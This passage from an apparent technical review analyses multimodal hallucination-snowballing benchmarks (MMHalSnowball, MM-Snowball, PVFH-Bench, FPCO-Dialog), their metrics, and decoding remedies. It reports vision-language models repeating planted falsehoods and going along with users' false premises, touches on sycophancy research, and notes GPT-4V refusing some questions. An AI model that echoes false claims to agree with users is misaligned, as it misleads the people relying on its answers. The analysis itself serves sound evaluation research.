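Zhong and colleagues began with false descriptions that the models had written themselves. They asked GPT-4V (an early version of GPT-4 that accepts images) and the open models LLaVA-1.5 and mPLUG-Owl2 to describe images in detail. When a description contained a hallucination, they asked a follow-up question about it in the same conversation, then asked the same question with only the image. They kept the questions that the model answered correctly from the image alone and checked by hand whether its earlier answer, given after the false description, matched the hallucination. It did in 59.1% of cases for GPT-4V, 73% for mPLUG-Owl2 and 74.5% for LLaVA-1.5.

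These are snowballed errors in the strict sense, and they follow from text the model generated itself, which is rare in this literature. The pilot was probably small, though. The published percentages match samples of 44, 51 and 37 questions (26 out of 44 is 59.1%, for example), and with so few questions each figure could easily be off by ten points or more.

The percentages also exclude every question that the model got wrong from the image alone. There were many of these, since none of the three models answered more than 56% of the pilot questions correctly without the description. The models would therefore have got many of their invented details wrong in a new conversation too, so those errors are not snowballed.

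For the main benchmark, Zhong and colleagues gave every model the same planted false descriptions. Searching each model's own descriptions for mistakes by hand is slow, and models that make different mistakes are hard to compare.

### How the benchmark plants a falsehood

The benchmark has 4,973 items, each with a photo, a false description in the model's turn and one follow-up question. Most of the questions come from GQA, a collection of questions about the objects in everyday photographs. The photographs also have short human descriptions of individual regions, taken from Visual Genome. Zhong and colleagues built a typical item in five steps:

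1. ChatGPT turns a question and its correct answer into a statement, such as "The animal to the right of the dog is a sheep."
2. ChatGPT replaces the correct answer with a false one, such as "cow". Its instructions call for an answer that excludes the correct one and looks very different from it.
3. A program makes the matching change in the region descriptions. From these and the false statement, ChatGPT writes a fluent description of fewer than 100 words that includes the falsehood.
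4. ChatGPT checks that the description contradicts the correct answer and supports the false one. Zhong and colleagues discard items that fail.
5. The conversation opens with a request to describe the image. The false description follows as if the tested model had written it, and then comes the original question.

The falsehoods fall into four types.

| Type | Items | Example of a planted claim | Follow-up question |
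|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 1,128 | A cow stands to the right of the dog | What is the animal to the right of the dog? |
| Attribute | 1,208 | The skateboarder wears red trousers | What color are the trousers? |
| Relation | 1,318 | The large fruit is on the right | On which side is the large fruit? |
| Imagination | 1,319 | There is a tree behind the bird | Is there a tree in this image? |

Despite its name, the existence type mostly concerns an object that is in the image but is misidentified in the description. The imagination type is closest to the example of the invented dog on the sofa. ChatGPT picks an absent object that would suit the scene, and the question asks whether it is in the image.

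Three people checked 400 of the items. They judged that the false answer contradicted the correct one in at least 99% of cases and that the description supported the false answer in 95 to 99%. Faulty items therefore cannot explain large effects.

The description states the false answer outright, so the model can answer by copying it. The benchmark therefore measures whether a model repeats a false claim, not whether it builds new falsehoods on that claim, as GPT-4 did when it invented a factorisation to support a wrong "No". The test is mild in that the planted answers should look very different from the true ones, so the image ought to contradict them clearly. A model's own mistakes more often concern things that are hard to make out.

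### Measuring how many answers flip

A drop in accuracy shows that the description does harm, but not whether the model adopted the falsehood or simply became confused. Zhong and colleagues therefore defined two further measures. Let D be the set of questions that the model answers correctly with only the image. For each question, write y⁺ for the correct answer, y⁻ for the planted one and a for the model's answer after the false description. Then

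flip rate = (questions in D for which a contains y⁻) / (questions in D)

weak flip rate = (questions in D for which a does not contain y⁺) / (questions in D)

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly from the image. After the false descriptions, 14 of those 70 answers are still correct, 53 match the planted falsehood and 3 are wrong in some other way. The flip rate is 53/70, or 76%, and the weak flip rate is 56/70, or 80%.

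"Contains" refers to the text of the answer. This criterion is crude, since an answer such as "a sheep, not a cow" would match both "sheep" and "cow". To limit such cases, Zhong and colleagues added a request to answer with a single word or phrase. The figures below were obtained with this request unless stated otherwise.

| Model | Correct, image only | Correct, after false description | Flip rate | Weak flip rate |
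|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 71.24% | 14.96% | 78.21% | 81.29% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 72.07% | 14.74% | 78.21% | 81.45% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 62.12% | 21.40% | 66.11% | 72.06% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 77.94% | 20.03% | 71.70% | 74.97% |
| CogVLM | 75.17% | 2.63% | 93.07% | 96.79% |
| GPT-4V | 60.49% | 52.00% | 23.30% | 27.69% |

All 15 open models in the study lost at least 31 percentage points of accuracy after a false description. CogVLM got almost everything wrong, even though it was among the best models when it had only the image. A larger language model did not help LLaVA-1.5.

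The models picked their words partly at random, so a few answers would change between runs anyway, but this hardly affects the averages. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran the benchmark with LLaVA-1.5-7B in *Support-Guided Triadic Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation in Multimodal Dialogue with LVLMs*. Accuracy was 71.00% with only the image and 14.72% after the false description.

### Why GPT-4V is hard to place

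GPT-4V's accuracy fell by only 8.5 points, but this is the net result of a larger loss and a gain. The false descriptions made it lose 28% of its correct answers (its weak flip rate), or 16.7 points of accuracy, so it must have gained about 8.3 points on questions that it had not answered correctly from the image alone. Fewer refusals are a more plausible explanation for this gain than better perception of the images. With only the image, GPT-4V declined to answer about 12% of the questions, apparently because of its safety rules, and it declined less often when the conversation already contained a description. The flip rate is the better measure here because it excludes the questions that GPT-4V refused when it had only the image.

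Requiring short answers probably made GPT-4V look worse. When Zhong and colleagues dropped the request for a single word or phrase, its flip rate fell from 23.30% to 14.26%, and some of its longer answers pointed out that the earlier description was wrong. LLaVA-1.5-7B's flip rate stayed at about 80%. But GPT-4V's weak flip rate rose to 43.95% in the same test. For nearly a third of the questions it had originally answered correctly, its new answer contained neither the correct word nor the planted one. Some of these answers may have been refusals or correct answers in other words, which text matching would count as wrong.

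In the pilot, GPT-4V repeated the falsehood in 59.1% of cases after its own false descriptions, far above its flip rate with the benchmark's planted ones. For LLaVA-1.5 the two rates are close, at 74.5% and 78.21%. The pilot asked about details that GPT-4V had already misread, which were presumably hard to see, while the falsehoods ChatGPT wrote for the benchmark often contradict content that is easy to see. That difference may be enough to explain GPT-4V's gap. To test whether it also matters who wrote the text, an experiment would have to use the same falsehood in both cases.

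### Imagined objects and the habit of answering "yes"

The risk also depends on the kind of falsehood.

| Type | LLaVA-1.5-7B correct, image only | LLaVA-1.5-7B correct, after false description | LLaVA-1.5-7B flip rate | GPT-4V flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagination | 81.65% | 1.14% | 98.79% | 10.01% |
| Existence | 60.82% | 9.22% | 79.30% | 21.83% |
| Attribute | 55.96% | 10.18% | 78.85% | 21.87% |
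| Relation | 83.76% | 38.09% | 57.07% | 45.78% |

LLaVA-1.5 denied that an imagined object was there in more than four out of five cases when it had only the image, but almost never did so once the history mentioned the object. However, the correct answer to every imagination question is "No" and the planted answer is "Yes", and Zhong and colleagues note that many vision-language models tend to answer "Yes" anyway. MiniGPT-4 answered only 5.69% of these questions correctly with no history.

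For LLaVA-1.5, this habit cannot be the whole explanation, because the model mostly overcame it when there was no description. It could still make a false "Yes" easier to induce than a false "No". A fair comparison would need many items in which the description says a plainly visible object is absent. Li and colleagues show one such item from the benchmark, in which the history says there is no train, although one is visible, and LLaVA-1.5 answers "No", but one example cannot show how common this is.

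GPT-4V, by contrast, was most resistant to imagined objects and least resistant to false relations, such as the wrong side of a table. Zhong and colleagues conclude that relations are the least prone to snowballing. That is true of LLaVA-1.5 but not of models in general, since the same table shows the reverse for GPT-4V and a 94.62% flip rate on relations for InstructBLIP.

### True and irrelevant histories

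Zhong and colleagues ran two controls to check whether the longer input alone caused the drop. In the first, ChatGPT wrote a description from the same human annotations in the same way, but with the correct statement in place of the false one. In the second, the first turn held a question and answer unrelated to the image's content. They designed both controls to be about as long as the false history.

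| Model | Image only | Irrelevant history | True description | False description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 71.24% | 65.35% | 89.28% | 14.96% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 37.12% | 35.11% | 67.67% | 5.75% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 77.94% | 77.12% | 91.27% | 20.03% |
| CogVLM | 75.17% | 74.68% | 93.20% | 2.63% |

The content of the earlier text matters far more than its length. Irrelevant history lowered LLaVA-1.5's score by about 6 points, while a false description lowered it by 56, so the extra turn can account for only about a tenth of the drop. For Qwen-VL-Chat and CogVLM, irrelevant history changed the score by less than one point.

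The same control also provides a baseline for the flip rate. With an irrelevant history, 14.93% of LLaVA-1.5's originally correct answers changed to the falsehood that the false description would have contained. This can happen by chance, especially when a question has only two plausible answers, such as "left" and "right". Perhaps 15 points of LLaVA-1.5's 78% flip rate would have occurred without the false description, which leaves an effect of more than 60 points.

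True descriptions raised accuracy in every open model, so relying on the history is not simply a defect. A LLaVA-1.5 that ignored all earlier text would score about 71% in every condition, and one that reads it scores 89% or 15%, depending on whether the text is true. If a description is true with probability q, reading it pays when

89.28q + 14.96(1 − q) > 71.24

which gives q > 0.757. By this estimate, LLaVA-1.5 does better to read the description only if the relevant statement is true more than about three times in four.

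Text that the model wrote itself should need to be right more often to help overall. The true descriptions came from human annotations and gave the model facts it had failed to extract from the image, whereas its own caption adds no new evidence. A true caption should therefore help less, while a false one may do just as much harm.

### The same effect with text from outside

A separate experiment produced the same pattern without placing anything in the model's turn. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave ten models an image, a question and a short text. GPT-4o wrote one text that led to the right answer and one that led to a wrong answer, and a third came from an unrelated Wikipedia article. LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, correctly answered 79.45% of ordinary questions about photographs without any text, 92.32% with the true text, 79.43% with the irrelevant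 text and 28.69% with the false text. Accuracy fell with the false text even though a sentence before it warned the models that it might contain errors.

This broader comparison qualifies two of MMHalSnowball's results. Size did help a little. With the false text, LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy was 37.61% for the 13-billion-parameter version and 42.87% for the 34-billion one. Closed models again lost less accuracy. GPT-4o fell from 78.39% to 70.75%, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet did not fall.

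Deng, Cao and colleagues also measured each model's confidence when it had only the image or only the text. Models tended to follow the text when they were confident in the text and unsure of the image, and to follow the image when it gave the clearer answer. This roughly matches the log-odds example in the first section, where the same sentence changes a weak visual judgement but not a strong one. It also fits the pilot, in which GPT-4V often repeated its errors about details it had already misread.

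The balance also depends on training. Fine-tuning LLaVA-NeXT-7B on 1,000 examples, some with true text, some with false text and some with irrelevant text, raised its accuracy with false text from 28.69% to 71.25%. Its accuracy fell by 2 points with no text and by about 5 points with true text.

### Telling the model to look at the image

The simplest remedy, asking the model to use the image, did not help. When Zhong and colleagues added "Please answer the question based on the given image" to each question, accuracy after a false description fell slightly, from 14.96% to 13.41% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 15.91% to 13.83% for ShareGPT4V, a related model trained on more detailed captions. Zhong and colleagues suggest that these models are poor at following complex instructions.

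The instruction's wording may be part of the problem. It does not warn the model that the description is wrong, and since a description is supposed to be based on the image, repeating it does not obviously break the instruction. In the *Words or Vision* tests, Deng and colleagues had a little more success asking models to focus on the image. This raised accuracy with the false text by about 6 points for LLaVA-NeXT-7B and 4 for Qwen2-VL-7B, but both still scored far lower than they did without the false text.

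### How Residual Visual Decoding works

Zhong and colleagues also proposed a training-free method, Residual Visual Decoding. At each token, the model runs once with the full conversation and once with only the image, the current question and the answer so far. The false description cannot affect the second run, because it is not in the input. The method then blends the logits from the two runs. With v for the image, h for the history, x for the current question and y for a candidate token, the formula is

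blended logit = α × logit(y | v, x) + (1 − α) × logit(y | v, h, x)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the model generates as usual, and at 1 it ignores the history.

Suppose a photo shows a blue car that the history describes as red. With the history, "red" has a logit of 5 and "blue" has 2. Without it, "red" has 1 and "blue" has 4. The blended logit is 5 − 4α for "red" and 2 + 2α for "blue".

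| α | "Red" | "Blue" | More likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 | Red |
| 0.25 | 4 | 2.5 | Red |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| 0.75 | 2 | 3.5 | Blue |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | Blue |

"Blue" wins only when α is above 0.5. A fixed high value would correct many errors, but the model would then also lose what it needs from the conversation. Zhong and colleagues therefore set α anew for each token. A third run gives the model only the question, with neither image nor history, and the method compares its prediction with that of the run that had the image:

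τ = JSD( p(y | v, x), p(y | x) )

α = min(βτ, 1)

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no likely token in common. β sets the strength of the correction and is 2 in the main experiments. The image is meant to matter more when it changes the prediction. For "What colour is the car?", the model can only guess without the image, so τ should be large. For "What did I ask you before?", the image doesn't help, so the predictions with and without it should be similar, and α stays low enough for the model to use the history.

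This rule can be too cautious, leaving the model with the wrong answer even when the image clearly supports the right one. In the example, the run with the image and question gives "blue" a probability of 0.95, if "red" and "blue" are the only candidates. Suppose the model gives them equal probability when it has only the question. Then τ is about 0.21 and α about 0.42, so the blended logits are 3.3 for "red" and 2.8 for "blue", and the model still answers "red". With β = 3, α rises to 0.63 and the model answers "blue".

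### What the correction gains

The table gives accuracy after a false description. Visual contrastive decoding is an earlier training-free method that compares the normal prediction with one from a distorted copy of the image.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | mPLUG-Owl2 | ShareGPT4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.96% | 7.82% | 15.91% |
| Instruction to use the image | 13.41% | 7.78% | 13.83% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 17.29% | 8.77% | 16.77% |
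| Residual Visual Decoding | 32.84% | 22.54% | 37.50% |

The difference between the two decoding methods makes sense if the contributions of image and text to a logit add together, as in the first section's example. Contrastive decoding keeps the false description in both runs, so subtracting one run from the other amplifies the image's contribution but leaves the text's at full strength. In Residual Visual Decoding, one run lacks the description, so blending the runs scales the text's contribution by 1 − α.

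The gains are large, but LLaVA-1.5 recovers only about a third of the 56 points it lost to the false description. Its flip rate fell from 78.21% to 53.52%, so it still adopted the planted falsehood in more than half of the questions it could otherwise answer. Zhong and colleagues report a fall from 86.63% to 39.15% for mPLUG-Owl2, but the second figure looks like a mistake because their separate rates for the four types of falsehood average about 65%. That average would make the improvement about 22 points instead of 47.

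Imagined objects remained the hardest case. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on them rose only from 1.14% to 12.13%, compared with a rise from 9.22% to 37.94% on existence questions. The way the method sets α may contribute to this. If a model gives "yes" and "no" equal probability without the image, τ cannot exceed 0.31, even when the image makes one answer certain. With β = 2, α therefore cannot exceed 0.62, which may be too low to outweigh a description that explicitly names the object.

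### What the correction costs

A method that gives less weight to the history also gives less weight to its true parts. When the description was true, Residual Visual Decoding lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 88.74% to 83.87% in the rerun by Li and colleagues. Accuracy fell by a similar amount in two other models.

To test whether a model could still use the conversation, Zhong and colleagues devised a task called "Who Provides This Image". They took true descriptions and inserted a sentence attributing the image to a source with a random six-digit number. They then asked "Who provided this image?" and offered the correct number, another random number and "None of the options are correct" as answers. The photo contains no clue, so a model had to use the conversation to do better than a one-in-three guess. Without any correction, LLaVA-1.5 scored 92.84% on the 1,005 items.

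The next table shows how the two scores change as the correction grows. Zhong and colleagues also tried another measure of difference, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. It usually gives larger values and so a stronger correction.

| β | After false description, Jensen–Shannon | Memory task, Jensen–Shannon | After false description, Kullback–Leibler | Memory task, Kullback–Leibler |
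|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.96% | 92.84% | 14.96% | 92.84% |
| 1 | 23.23% | 91.94% | 37.22% | 86.57% |
| 2 | 32.84% | 91.54% | 53.85% | 66.37% |
| 3 | 41.30% | 87.36% | 59.36% | 49.85% |

The strongest setting brings accuracy after a false description to within 12 points of the score without any history, but the model then fails half of the memory questions. The Jensen–Shannon version has the better trade-off, and at β = 3 it beats the Kullback–Leibler version at β = 1 on both scores. Both versions still trade one score against the other, because α is a single weight on the whole history and cannot suppress a false sentence while preserving a true one beside it. A later method by Li and colleagues, which weakens only the doubtful answers in the history, reached 48.34% on the false descriptions with LLaVA-1.5.

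The memory task is also easy for this method because the image is irrelevant to a six-digit number, so τ should stay small. Ordinary follow-up questions often need both the image and the history. If a user asks about a dog and then asks "What colour is it?", the model cannot tell what "it" refers to in the run without the history. It may confidently give the colour of a sofa in the image instead. Because the image strongly affects that answer, τ will be high and the method will discount the history when the model needs it. Questions in MMHalSnowball make sense on their own, so the benchmark would not reveal this failure. In the six-turn conversations of *MM-Snowball*, where some questions refer back in this way, Residual Visual Decoding left accuracy almost unchanged.

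## Six turns with a false premise

A single follow-up question cannot show whether an error grows as a conversation continues. *MM-Snowball*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, extends the test to six turns. Zhong and colleagues planted the falsehood in the model's turn, but in *MM-Snowball* a user introduces it by asking about something that is not in the picture. Such a question has a false premise because it takes for granted something the image contradicts.

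The benchmark contains 4,992 dialogues, and the researchers drew 2,000 of them at random for testing. In each scripted dialogue, one simulated speaker plays a user who tries to mislead the model, and another writes a correct and a false answer for every turn.

### What each turn asks

An invented dialogue illustrates the plan that all the scripts follow. Its photo shows a cat asleep on a blue sofa and no other animals.

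1. Turn 1 tests basic recognition, such as what an object is or how many there are. The user asks what animal is on the sofa, and the correct answer is a cat. This turn provides the baseline.
2. Turn 2 asks for finer detail, such as a colour or a position. The user asks which end of the sofa the cat's head is at.
3. Turn 3 introduces the false premise. The user asks why the dog is barking at the cat. A correct answer points out that there is no dog, while a false one offers a reason, perhaps that the dog wants to play.
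4. Turn 4 refers to the invented object only by a pronoun. The user asks how big it is compared with the cat, and "it" makes sense only in light of the earlier conversation.
5. Turn 5 asks for an inference from the falsehood. The user asks whether the cat will run away, since it is barking so loudly.
6. Turn 6 tells the model to look closely at the image again and asks which animals are there.

If a model accepts at turn 3 that there is a dog, it has to invent the dog's size at turn 4 and the dog's effect on the cat at turn 5. The later turns therefore test whether the model builds new falsehoods on the first one.

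GPT-5 grades each answer by whether it means the same as the scripted correct answer. Its grades had a correlation above 0.85 with those of three human experts. Even so, this grading is strict at the later turns. If the model answers at turn 5 that the cat looks fast asleep and will probably stay put, it describes the cat correctly but fails if the scripted answer says there is no dog.

### Two scores for a whole dialogue

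The researchers summarise each model's results in two scores. Write A₁ for accuracy at turn 1 and A₅ for accuracy at turn 5. Then

Visual Fading Ratio = (A₁ − A₅) / A₁

Snowballing Resistance Score = (dialogues with correct answers at turns 3, 4 and 5) / (all dialogues)

GPT-5 answered 67.95% of questions correctly at turn 1 and 49.35% at turn 5, so its fading ratio is 18.6/67.95, or 27.37%. A negative ratio means the model did better at turn 5 than at turn 1. A dialogue counts toward the resistance score only if the model makes no mistakes in the three middle turns.

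The table gives results for seven of the 11 models, all in per cent.

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 | Resistance score | Fading ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.35 | 31.60 | 1.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 33.10 | 0.00 | 99.19 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.30 | 26.95 | 32.75 | 8.60 | 3.15 | 46.90 | 0.15 | 93.86 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 59.95 | 33.30 | 56.95 | 26.70 | 9.35 | 69.35 | 4.15 | 84.40 |
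| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.25 | 34.95 | 50.95 | 24.25 | 10.60 | 74.40 | 3.25 | 82.97 |
| GPT-5 | 67.95 | 38.95 | 46.70 | 51.85 | 49.35 | 77.80 | 23.25 | 27.37 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65.05 | 37.45 | 61.25 | 59.45 | 65.15 | 76.35 | 36.95 | −0.15 |
| Seed-1.6 | 65.60 | 37.80 | 69.25 | 63.95 | 62.55 | 78.25 | 41.70 | 4.65 |

At turn 5, GPT-5, Kimi K2.5 (from the Chinese lab Moonshot) and Seed-1.6 (from ByteDance) answered between 49% and 65% of the questions correctly, while the other eight models scored below 18%. One of those eight, the 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.6V, was the most accurate model at turn 1, so good basic recognition does not protect a model in later turns.

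Rejecting the false premise when it first appears also does not guarantee correct answers later. Qwen3-VL-32B answered turn 3 correctly more often than GPT-5 did, but by turn 5 it was 40 points behind. Combining the resistance score with the accuracy at turn 3 shows that Qwen3-VL-32B made a mistake at turn 4 or 5 in 93% of the dialogues where it had handled turn 3 correctly, compared with 50% for GPT-5.

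GPT-5's mistakes also cluster in the same dialogues. If its answers at the three middle turns were independent, it would get all three right in about 12% of dialogues, but it did so in 23.25%. A mistake at turn 3 may lead to mistakes at turns 4 and 5, but as with captions, a mix of easy and hard cases could produce the same clustering.

### Harder questions or a longer history

The researchers see two V shapes in these results. Accuracy falls at turn 2 and recovers at turn 3 in the stronger models, then falls again by turn 5 and recovers at turn 6. They attribute both falls to the history, which they think gradually outweighs the image. But the kind of question also changes at each turn, and some kinds are harder than others.

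Scores seem to have dropped at turn 2 because that turn was harder. All 11 models lost between 19 and 30 points. LLaVA-1.5, which later accepted almost every falsehood, lost 29.75 points, and GPT-5, which rejected about half of them, lost 29.00. If the conversation history had caused the drop, LLaVA-1.5 should have lost far more than GPT-5. In the control run by Zhong and colleagues, an irrelevant first exchange also reduced LLaVA-1.5's performance only slightly. GPT-5, Kimi K2.5 and Seed-1.6 all had their lowest score at turn 2, before the user asked about the invented object.

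The researchers also removed turn 1 or turn 2 at random and ran the remaining five turns. The same pattern appeared earlier in the dialogue, and the fading ratio stayed about the same. They conclude that the collapse does not depend on the false premise coming at turn 3. But the result also suggests that the collapse hardly depends on how much text comes before it, which fits poorly with the idea that a growing history weakens the image's influence. However, removing one short exchange is a small change, and a much longer conversation could behave differently.

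The fading ratio has the same problem as the V shapes. It compares a plain question about the sofa with a question about the consequences of barking by a dog that isn't in the image. A model that is bad at rejecting false premises would have a high ratio even if its view of the image had not faded.

*MM-Snowball* reports no counterfactual test, which would ask the turn-5 question again after a different history. Deleting the whole history would make it unclear what "it" refers to, so a better control would keep the user's questions and change only the answers between them. Li and colleagues did vary the history on VisDiaHalBench, an older set of 5,000 five-turn dialogues. They asked the last question with no history, with true answers, and with false answers.

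### Whether the image is suppressed or lost

Every model improved at turn 6. Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy rose from 9.35% at turn 5 to 69.35% at turn 6, so in at least 60% of the dialogues it answered turn 5 wrongly and turn 6 correctly. The researchers infer that the false conversation suppresses the visual evidence but does not erase it.

Later text was unlikely to erase the image information. In the usual design of open vision-language models, each token's internal representation depends only on that token and the ones before it. If the image comes first, nothing the user or model writes later can alter the image tokens, so they are as available at turn 6 as at turn 1. How much the model draws on them can change, but measuring that requires looking inside the network.

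Suppression is plausible, but turn 6 is a weak test of it. Nine of the 11 models scored 7 to 16 points higher at turn 6 than at turn 1. If turn 6 only reversed the suppression, accuracy should return to roughly its turn 1 level and rise no further. Either the questions at turn 6 are easier, or the instruction to look closely helps in some other way.

Asking the model to look again could help by signalling that something is wrong. People seldom ask this after a good answer, so a model might improve simply by withdrawing whatever it has just said. In the invented dialogue, it would drop the dog and be left with the cat, which the conversation has already mentioned. It could then answer correctly without using the image. Running turn 6 with the image removed would show how often this happens, as would running it after an entirely true conversation, where withdrawing the last claim would be a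 mistake.

An earlier result also suggests that the instruction alone cannot explain LLaVA-1.5's recovery. In the test by Zhong and colleagues, the question stayed the same, and asking LLaVA-1.5 to use the image did not help. At turn 6 of *MM-Snowball*, both the question and the instruction change, and LLaVA-1.5's score rose from 0.50% to 33.10%. An easier question probably accounts for some of that rise.

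A model may also detect at turn 5 that the image contains no dog but answer anyway, treating the question as hypothetical. Its answer would count as wrong even though the conversation had not weakened its use of the image. The recovery is still good news for users, because most of these models can describe the image correctly after a misleading conversation if asked to check. LLaVA-1.5 is the main exception, since it remained far below its turn 1 score.

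### The user's falsehood and the model's own

By turn 5, the user has referred to the dog three times. If the model went along with this at turns 3 and 4, its own answers describe the dog too. A wrong answer at turn 5 could therefore come from agreeing with the user or from relying on the model's earlier answers, and only the second would be snowballing.

It therefore matters whose answers are in the history, and *MM-Snowball* does not make this clear. The scripts include a false answer for every turn, which an experimenter could plant, and the researchers mention misleading statements as early as turns 1 and 2. But they also describe snowballing as a model treating text it has generated as true, which suggests that the history holds the tested model's own answers.

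The scores are some evidence that the history contained planted answers rather than the model's own. Qwen3-VL-32B later went wrong in 93% of the dialogues in which it had first handled turn 3 correctly. So many reversals would be surprising if the history had included its own statement that there was no dog. A planted answer that accepted the dog would easily explain them, but repeated pressure from the user might too. It remains uncertain whether the benchmark tests a model's own text at all.

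False premises mislead models even without a prior conversation. In *PVFH-Bench*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) took 258 COCO photographs and chose for each an absent object that resembles something in the picture, such as a magazine where there is a newspaper. With no conversation history, they asked ten models whether the object was there and, separately, a question that assumed it was, such as one asking where it was. The models answered correctly 77.78% of the time when asked whether the object was there, but only 43.51% of the time when the question presupposed it. Wang and colleagues note a similar effect in people. In 1975, the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus showed that people were more likely to report having seen an object if an earlier question had presupposed it.

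Two of the models also appear in *MM-Snowball*, which allows a rough comparison. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Qwen3-VL-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single question: is the look-alike object there? | 74.03 | 80.62 |
| Single question presupposing the look-alike object | 58.14 | 58.14 |
| Single question presupposing an ordinary absent object | 88.37 | 81.40 |
| *MM-Snowball*, turn 3 | 56.95 | 51.45 |
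| *MM-Snowball*, turn 5 | 9.35 | 5.05 |

With look-alike objects, a single question did almost as much damage as turn 3, so the first two turns may contribute little. The models did much better on single questions about ordinary absent objects, so the comparison depends on how easily someone could mistake the falsehoods in *MM-Snowball* for something real. The images and questions also differ. Even so, neither Qwen model scored nearly as low on a single question as it did at turn 5, so something in the later turns does extra damage, either the false history or the demand for an inference.

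A single question with a false premise can reduce a smaller model's accuracy to almost zero. Google's Gemma-3-4B was right about look-alike objects in 62.79% of cases when asked whether they were there, but in only 1.94% when the question presupposed that they were. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy at turn 3 was similarly low, at 1.70%, and could have been that low without any snowballing.

A model's own text can add to the effect of the premise within a single answer. When Wang and colleagues switched on reasoning in five models, average accuracy on the questions that presupposed a look-alike fell from 60.93% to 40.16%. The models' accuracy at judging whether the object was there rose slightly, from about 79% to 81%, so reasoning did not make them generally worse at recognising objects. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models carry the premise through their chain of thought and come to treat weak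 visual cues as evidence for the object.

A model might also go along with a user for reasons that have little to do with pleasing them. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) examines this in text-only models, using factual multiple-choice questions with a false claim in the prompt. The models also followed the claim when it came from a source other than the user. When the user and another source disagreed and a model changed its answer, it tended to side with whichever the prompt presented as more trustworthy. Telling the model that the user would see its answer, or that only a private grader would, made little difference.

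This pattern suggests that the models treated the user's claim as evidence. If vision-language models do the same, the user's question and the model's reply both compete with the image, though one may influence the model more than the other. In Tsui's experiments with text models, a mistake in the model's own reply was much harder to correct than the same mistake in a user's message.

An experiment could measure the two influences separately by keeping all the user's questions fixed and changing only the model's answer at turn 3. In one version the model would answer that there is no dog, and in the other that the dog wants to play. Any difference at turn 5 would come from that answer. Replacing the last question with a neutral one about which animals are in the picture would test whether the answer still matters when the user stops insisting.

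### The same premise for seven turns

GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 are no longer their developers' newest models. *FPCO-Dialog* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including 2026 releases from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. It also avoids two of the problems above, because the false premise stays the same from turn to turn and the history contains the tested model's own replies.

Each of the 1,080 dialogues concerns one object in a photograph. The user describes the object correctly for three turns and wrongly for the next seven, for example by calling a train a bus. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether each reply corrected the mistake, and they agreed well with human experts on a sample of 360 replies.

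Over the seven turns, the models corrected about 56% of wrong identities, 41% of wrong attributes and 15% of wrong locations. They made unnecessary corrections in only about 1% of replies to correct descriptions, so a high score does not come from contradicting the user at random. The rate for locations stayed low when Ma and colleagues tried other wordings. GPT-4V was similarly weak on false relations in the test by Zhong and colleagues.

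Some models corrected the user at about the same rate throughout, while others did so noticeably less often after the first false turn. A model can therefore keep correcting the user through a long run of false premises, even when its own replies are in the history. This makes it more likely that the changing questions in *MM-Snowball* contribute to its steep decline.

The correction rate can also fall without snowballing. A model that has already explained that the bus is a train doesn't need to repeat this in all six turns. Another model may answer a question about the "bus" without comment because it did not detect the mismatch, or because the user obviously means the train. Ma and colleagues therefore do not count an uncorrected premise as an error. An uncorrected premise is less ambiguous when the object is wholly invented, because any explanation of why an absent dog is barking would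 be false.

### What Conflict-Aware Visual Rectification gains

*MM-Snowball* also proposes a remedy, Conflict-Aware Visual Rectification, a training-free method with two parts. The first works inside the network. At a given layer, the method converts the internal state into a provisional prediction of the next token and calculates its entropy, which is high when the prediction is spread over many tokens. If the entropy exceeds a set threshold, the method mixes image information into the output of one of the layer's components:

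new output = (1 − λ) × (usual output) + λ × (weighted sum of the image tokens)

Image tokens that resemble the current internal state get more weight, and λ controls how much of the mixture comes from the image. The second part blends predictions made with and without the history, using the same formula as Residual Visual Decoding.

The gains are tiny. At turn 5, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy rose from 3.15% to 3.50%, or from 63 correct answers in 2,000 dialogues to 70, and LLaVA-1.5 gained three correct answers. At turn 6, the method added 19 correct answers for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 43 for LLaVA-1.5, but by then the user had already told the model to check the image.

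Seven extra correct answers could easily be chance. A sign test compares the number of answers that improved with the number that got worse. At the usual 5% threshold, this gain would be significant only if at most one answer had changed from right to wrong.

The turn 1 scores also indicate how noisy the results are. There is no history at turn 1, so the two runs in Residual Visual Decoding are identical and blending them should change nothing. Yet with that method, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy at turn 1 was 1.10 points lower than without it, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's was 0.50 points higher. Random variation shrinks as accuracy approaches zero, so these differences would correspond to roughly 0.2 to 0.4 points at turn 5. The new method's gain of 0.35 points is within that range.

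Blending in a run without the history is unlikely to work here, because the user's current question also contains the falsehood. Zhong and colleagues used a neutral follow-up question in their test, so deleting the history removed the false claim. At turn 5 of the invented dialogue, deleting the history leaves the claim that something is barking in the question, and removes the earlier turns that identified the cat as the only animal on the sofa.

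## Conversations the model wrote itself

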